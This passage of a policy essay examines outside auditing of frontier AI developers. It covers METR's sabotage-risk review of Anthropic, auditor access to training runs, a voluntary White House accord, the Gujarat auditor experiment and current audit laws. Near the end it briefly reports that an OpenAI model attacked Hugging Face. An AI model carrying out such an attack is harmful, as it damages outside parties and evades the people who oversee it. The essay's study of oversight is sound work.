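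A dishonest company would be much harder to catch. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. METR had deeper access in 2026, which makes deception more difficult because false benchmark scores would have to match the compute records and the interviews. Access alone does not provide the protections that nuclear inspectors use, such as instruments that sign their readings. There is no public sign that Anthropic falsified anything, but METR's assessment was not designed to rule it out.

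People with no inside access depend on the company even more. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate the speed-up from this figure. Kwa (2026) calculated that if each line was as useful as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Other METR staff disagreed. Kwa could vary the economic model, but he could not inspect the code to check whether the extra lines were as useful as the old ones.

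### Access while a model is training

On October 15, nine weeks into METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Evaluators with this access can look for documents that nobody selected for them, which makes it harder for a company to show them only favourable evidence, although they still have to search using the company's systems.

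METR lists training metrics among the things it received for the November assessment but does not mention access to a training run in progress. It is not publicly known whether METR or any other outside evaluator has ever had such access for a frontier model.

An evaluator with live access to a training run could, for example, demand a hash of the weights at a random moment, as in Shavit's proposal. Once the run is over, the evaluator can only work with the checkpoints and logs the developer kept. Even during the run, though, an evaluator watching through Anthropic's own software would still be using an in-environment monitor, and would need an independent way to confirm that the weights shown on the screen were the ones in the chips.

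## Who selects, pays and checks outside AI auditors

METR and Anthropic negotiated the terms of their assessment, and other AI companies will soon be negotiating with auditors too. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord commits the companies to outside audits of their safety controls but lets them decide most of the terms.

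### The accord and its deadlines

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into outside systems.
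2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer matters most here because it includes training. A weight monitor would be one of that layer's controls, and the external auditor would have to find out whether the monitor could be trusted.

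The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies met with the Super Intelligence Force, the government task force that oversees the accord, and agreed on the dates below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
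| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies have four weeks to hire an auditor, and that deadline comes a month before the one for the standards. An auditor hired in December may at first have little to measure the company against. It might be tempted to help write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work.

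None of this is legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that its measures might eventually become law.

### Terms still to be settled

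Each company will hire its own auditor, so it will probably also choose and pay that auditor. Desai (2026) argues in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who may audit. Her description of the gap still seems correct, and people with less to gain have raised the same problem.

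Auditors' access to training is also unsettled. Suppose the courier firm had signed the accord and its auditor had to assess the weight monitor. The auditor could read the firm's description of the monitor, examine its logs after training, or take its own snapshots of the weights during a run. Any of these would count as an assessment, but only the last would give the auditor evidence that the firm had not handled first.

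In their published commitments, the companies also don't promise to release the auditor's findings, which go to the board committee. The public might therefore learn even less than it did from METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. The companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that an auditor's terms of employment affect its honesty (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

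Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. The auditors visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the plant's air and water. The system had safeguards on paper. The state recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

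Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly placed 233 in a reformed system. The other 240 kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

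- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

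Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there did not know this might happen, so comparing the two sets of readings shows how they behaved when they expected no check.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | About 67% |
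| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 55.7% | About 61.5% |
| Difference, or falsely reported compliance | 28.8 percentage points | About 5.4 percentage points |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors reported roughly two-thirds of those as compliant. Under the new system, they reported about one in seven over-limit readings as compliant.

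Auditors under the old system also tended to invent readings that would not stand out. They reported that 73% of plants had airborne particle levels just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Repeat measurements found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Under the reform, auditors still reported 39% of plants in that range, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements, so false reporting had not disappeared.

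Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the reformed system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. If readings followed a bell curve, this would move a median plant to about the 42nd percentile of plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punished large violations most severely. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits.

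### What would carry over to AI

| Feature | Gujarat reform | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | Each company hires its own |
| Payment | Flat fee from a central fund | No published rule |
| Repeat measurements | 20% of readings, unannounced | No published requirement |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | No published rule |
| Penalty for the audited party | Closure, fines or loss of utilities | None in law |

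The accord is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reformed one. In some ways it is weaker than the old system, which had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve one client and a regulator that could shut down a plant.

Copying only one part of the reform would be unwise. The experiment tested all four parts together, so Duflo and colleagues could not measure how much each contributed, though non-experimental evidence suggested that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A generous fee does not stop a plant from bribing its auditor if nobody checks the readings. Repeat measurements do little good if plants can still choose lenient auditors, because a reputation for leniency will keep attracting clients. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

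In the courier example, random assignment would prevent the firm from choosing a lenient auditor. Suppose five auditors are qualified to examine the firm, and one tends to overlook hospital deliveries. The firm could hire that auditor every year if it made the choice itself, but with random assignment it would get that auditor about one year in five.

The Gujarat experiment had 34 to 42 audit firms, but very few organisations can evaluate a frontier AI developer. Random assignment among two or three evaluators would still weaken the link between a favourable report and future business, but each developer would soon know all the evaluators and what to expect from them.

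An AI auditor's measurements are also harder to repeat. A textile plant is likely to emit similar pollutants ten days later, whereas a training run is a single event. A second auditor can test the finished model again or replay part of the run, but it can't recover a snapshot that nobody took. Pollution laws set numerical limits, while two honest AI auditors may disagree about whether a safety control is adequate, so a difference between their reports is weaker evidence that one of them was careless or dishonest.

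Gujarat's auditors could take their own samples from a plant's chimney or outlet pipe, which is the most important difference for a weight monitor. An AI auditor who relies on the developer's logs may report them honestly and still be wrong. The reform solved a reporting problem, so it would do little for coverage or fidelity.

Even in Gujarat, the plants knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls properly just for that day, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Still, the study makes it hard to assume that professional standards alone will keep auditors honest when the client chooses and pays them.

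### Checking the auditor

The most familiar safeguard is accreditation, in which an official body sets minimum qualifications and admits only auditors that meet them. Desai recommends accreditation where appropriate, together with disclosure of commercial ties before work begins and independent reviews of quality. Accreditation would keep out unqualified firms, but Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they were certified. The state could revoke their certificates but had little independent evidence of which auditors deserved to lose them.

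Repeat measurements supply that evidence. Suppose the courier's auditor reports that it replayed 20 segments of a training run and all of them matched the record. A second party then picks four at random and replays them. If the auditor made up 10 of the 20 results, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it made up only two, the chance is about 37%. The method is therefore better at catching an auditor who routinely skips the work than one who covers up a single embarrassing result.

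A third option is a public inspector of auditors. After several US accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. It also inspects the largest audit firms every year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar body in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. With only six companies in the accord, such a body could initially review every audit instead of a sample.

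However, under the US reform, public companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Inspections make dishonesty riskier, but auditors still have a reason to please their clients. Congress also did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of this. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

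Brundage and colleagues would add standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop for favourable terms, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI or test products commercially, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they too have an interest in how this market develops.

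Auditors might also behave better if a false report could ruin them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. But Andersen approved those books even though it had its reputation to lose. The threat of lawsuits or ruin also depends on somebody discovering the truth. Enron could not hide that it had run out of money, but a forbidden training run might never be discovered.

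Too much liability could also drive good auditors away. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as victims can still sue someone. They also want governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require audits when buying AI systems. An insurer that has to pay for an accident has a direct interest in an accurate audit, and a government that refuses to buy unaudited systems gives developers a commercial reason to accept audits.

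### Four levels of assurance

An audit can mean anything from a week of testing to an investigation of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
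| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller examination of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The information an auditor might need includes the model's internals, the training process, how computing power is divided, records of decisions and interviews with staff. METR received several of these from Anthropic in 2026, so its assessment had some features of the second level but was still far from the fourth.

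At the fourth level, the auditor of a training run would have to establish coverage, fidelity, interpretation and reporting without relying on the developer's honesty. Purpose-built hardware, network taps and replay schemes might each help with part of this, but nobody has combined them at the scale of a frontier model.

The lower levels are useful if everyone understands their limits. A company could honestly describe both an AAL-1 and an AAL-4 audit as "independent", although only the AAL-4 audit is designed to withstand a dishonest company. Publishing the level would help readers tell them apart. The commitments published under the accord do not mention a level.

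Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions stop being true. If the courier's auditor approves a weight monitor on March 1 and the firm changes its training code on March 8, the approval should not apply to later runs until somebody has checked the new code. They recommend automated monitoring for things that change quickly, reviews after major events, and periodic examinations of slower-changing matters, such as how the company makes safety decisions. For a weight monitor, control of software updates would need similar attention.

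The board, the company's executives and, in some cases, a regulator would get the full audit report, while everyone else would get a summary or redacted version.

### What existing laws can reach

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies mainly on documents. Large developers must publish their safety framework and a report with each new model release, and must report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

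A developer that lies in these documents risks a civil penalty, which gives the state some leverage over the covert adversary that Shavit describes. But SB 53 gives the state no routine right to examine a training run, so a false statement about training might be hard to detect. Employees who know the truth may be the best source of evidence, and the law protects certain whistleblowers.

Three states passed measures on outside auditors in 2026. The Transparency Coalition gives a broadly favourable account of them and advised lawmakers on some of the bills.

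| Law | Main provision | Reach into training |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers publish frameworks and reports, and report incidents | Documents only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers undergo a yearly independent audit, with rules on access and publication | Depends on what auditors may examine |
| California SB 813 | Working groups develop standards and procedures for auditors | None directly |
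| California AB 1405 | Only registered auditors may offer AI audits | None directly |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies how to license auditors | None yet |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can request documents and evaluate models | Training documents and models, but probably not live training |

Illinois goes furthest of the three, because it makes the audit mandatory. Its access rules could in principle let an auditor examine training records. But a 120-day training run could start after one yearly audit and finish well before the next. To collect evidence during such a run, an auditor would have to leave an instrument running between visits, as nuclear inspectors do.

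California's two new laws on auditor quality could prevent a company from hiring an obviously unqualified auditor, but a registered auditor may still depend on its client for future work, as Gujarat's certified auditors did. Virginia may consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Under the AI Act, it can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. This is the closest existing equivalent to Gujarat's random assignment because the developer does not choose the expert, although the Commission does not have to choose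 at random.

The Act also covers part of the training process. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model and give this documentation to the Commission on request. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computation threshold for systemic risk, which may be before training ends. That notice could help with coverage if the developer is honest. The experts can ask for access to the model and to source code, so they could compare the documentation with the finished model.

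None of this requires a developer to install a monitor in its training cluster. The Act also exempts research and development before release. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says some lawyers think the companies' internal testing falls under a research exemption. A developer might make the same argument about a training run whose model it kept for internal use. The Commission would probably contest this, and the outcome will matter a great deal if companies stop releasing their strongest models.

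### Who oversees the overseers

The Super Intelligence Force, which is in charge of the American accord, has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the force's chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. Such an organisation could draw on the companies' expertise and revise its standards quickly, but it would also let the audited companies shape the rules for their auditors. US accounting relied largely on self-regulation before Congress created the PCAOB.

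The government has a technical body that could check auditors' work, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this had raised concerns about the centre's independence (carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

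The White House negotiated the accord and prefers that companies police themselves, so it has a political interest in the accord appearing to work. This does not mean that anyone has altered a test result. But an informal reporting line also makes it harder for outsiders to find out who asked the centre for what. A public inspector of auditors would need protection from the government as well as from the companies.

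In June, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. They finished it by August 1, but the White House would not comment on whether the framework would be published, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president in September to release it. Some details of a review may need to stay confidential, such as test questions that a developer could train on. The rules for choosing reviewers and handling their findings are less sensitive, and the public cannot judge how much a favourable review means without seeing them.

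### Evaluators' ties to the companies

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing independent evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR, which investigated an OpenAI model's attack on the AI company Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee left to work at METR. Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement long concerned about dangers from AI.

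METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well suited to evaluating its models. The overlap between the field and the companies is wide. For example, one contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave few people who understand what they are auditing.

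Large contractors from outside the field, such as Booz Allen, already evaluate AI systems for clients, but many also want AI companies' business or use their products. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. A competitor would have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but it might exaggerate them, and the developer would be reluctant to show it anything about how the model was trained.

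In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms behaved differently when somebody other than the audited company chose, paid and checked them. This suggests that changing an auditor's terms can secure much of the independence needed, even when every available auditor has some connection to the industry. But the experiment tested commercial ties, and a flat fee may not remove the influence of a marriage or a former job. Disclosing such ties and adding a second auditor who doesn't share them would be sensible.

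METR refuses company money, but it still depends on each company for permission to return. A fixed term of access that the company could not cut short after an unwelcome report would protect an unpaid evaluator's independence, as the central fund did for Gujarat's auditors.
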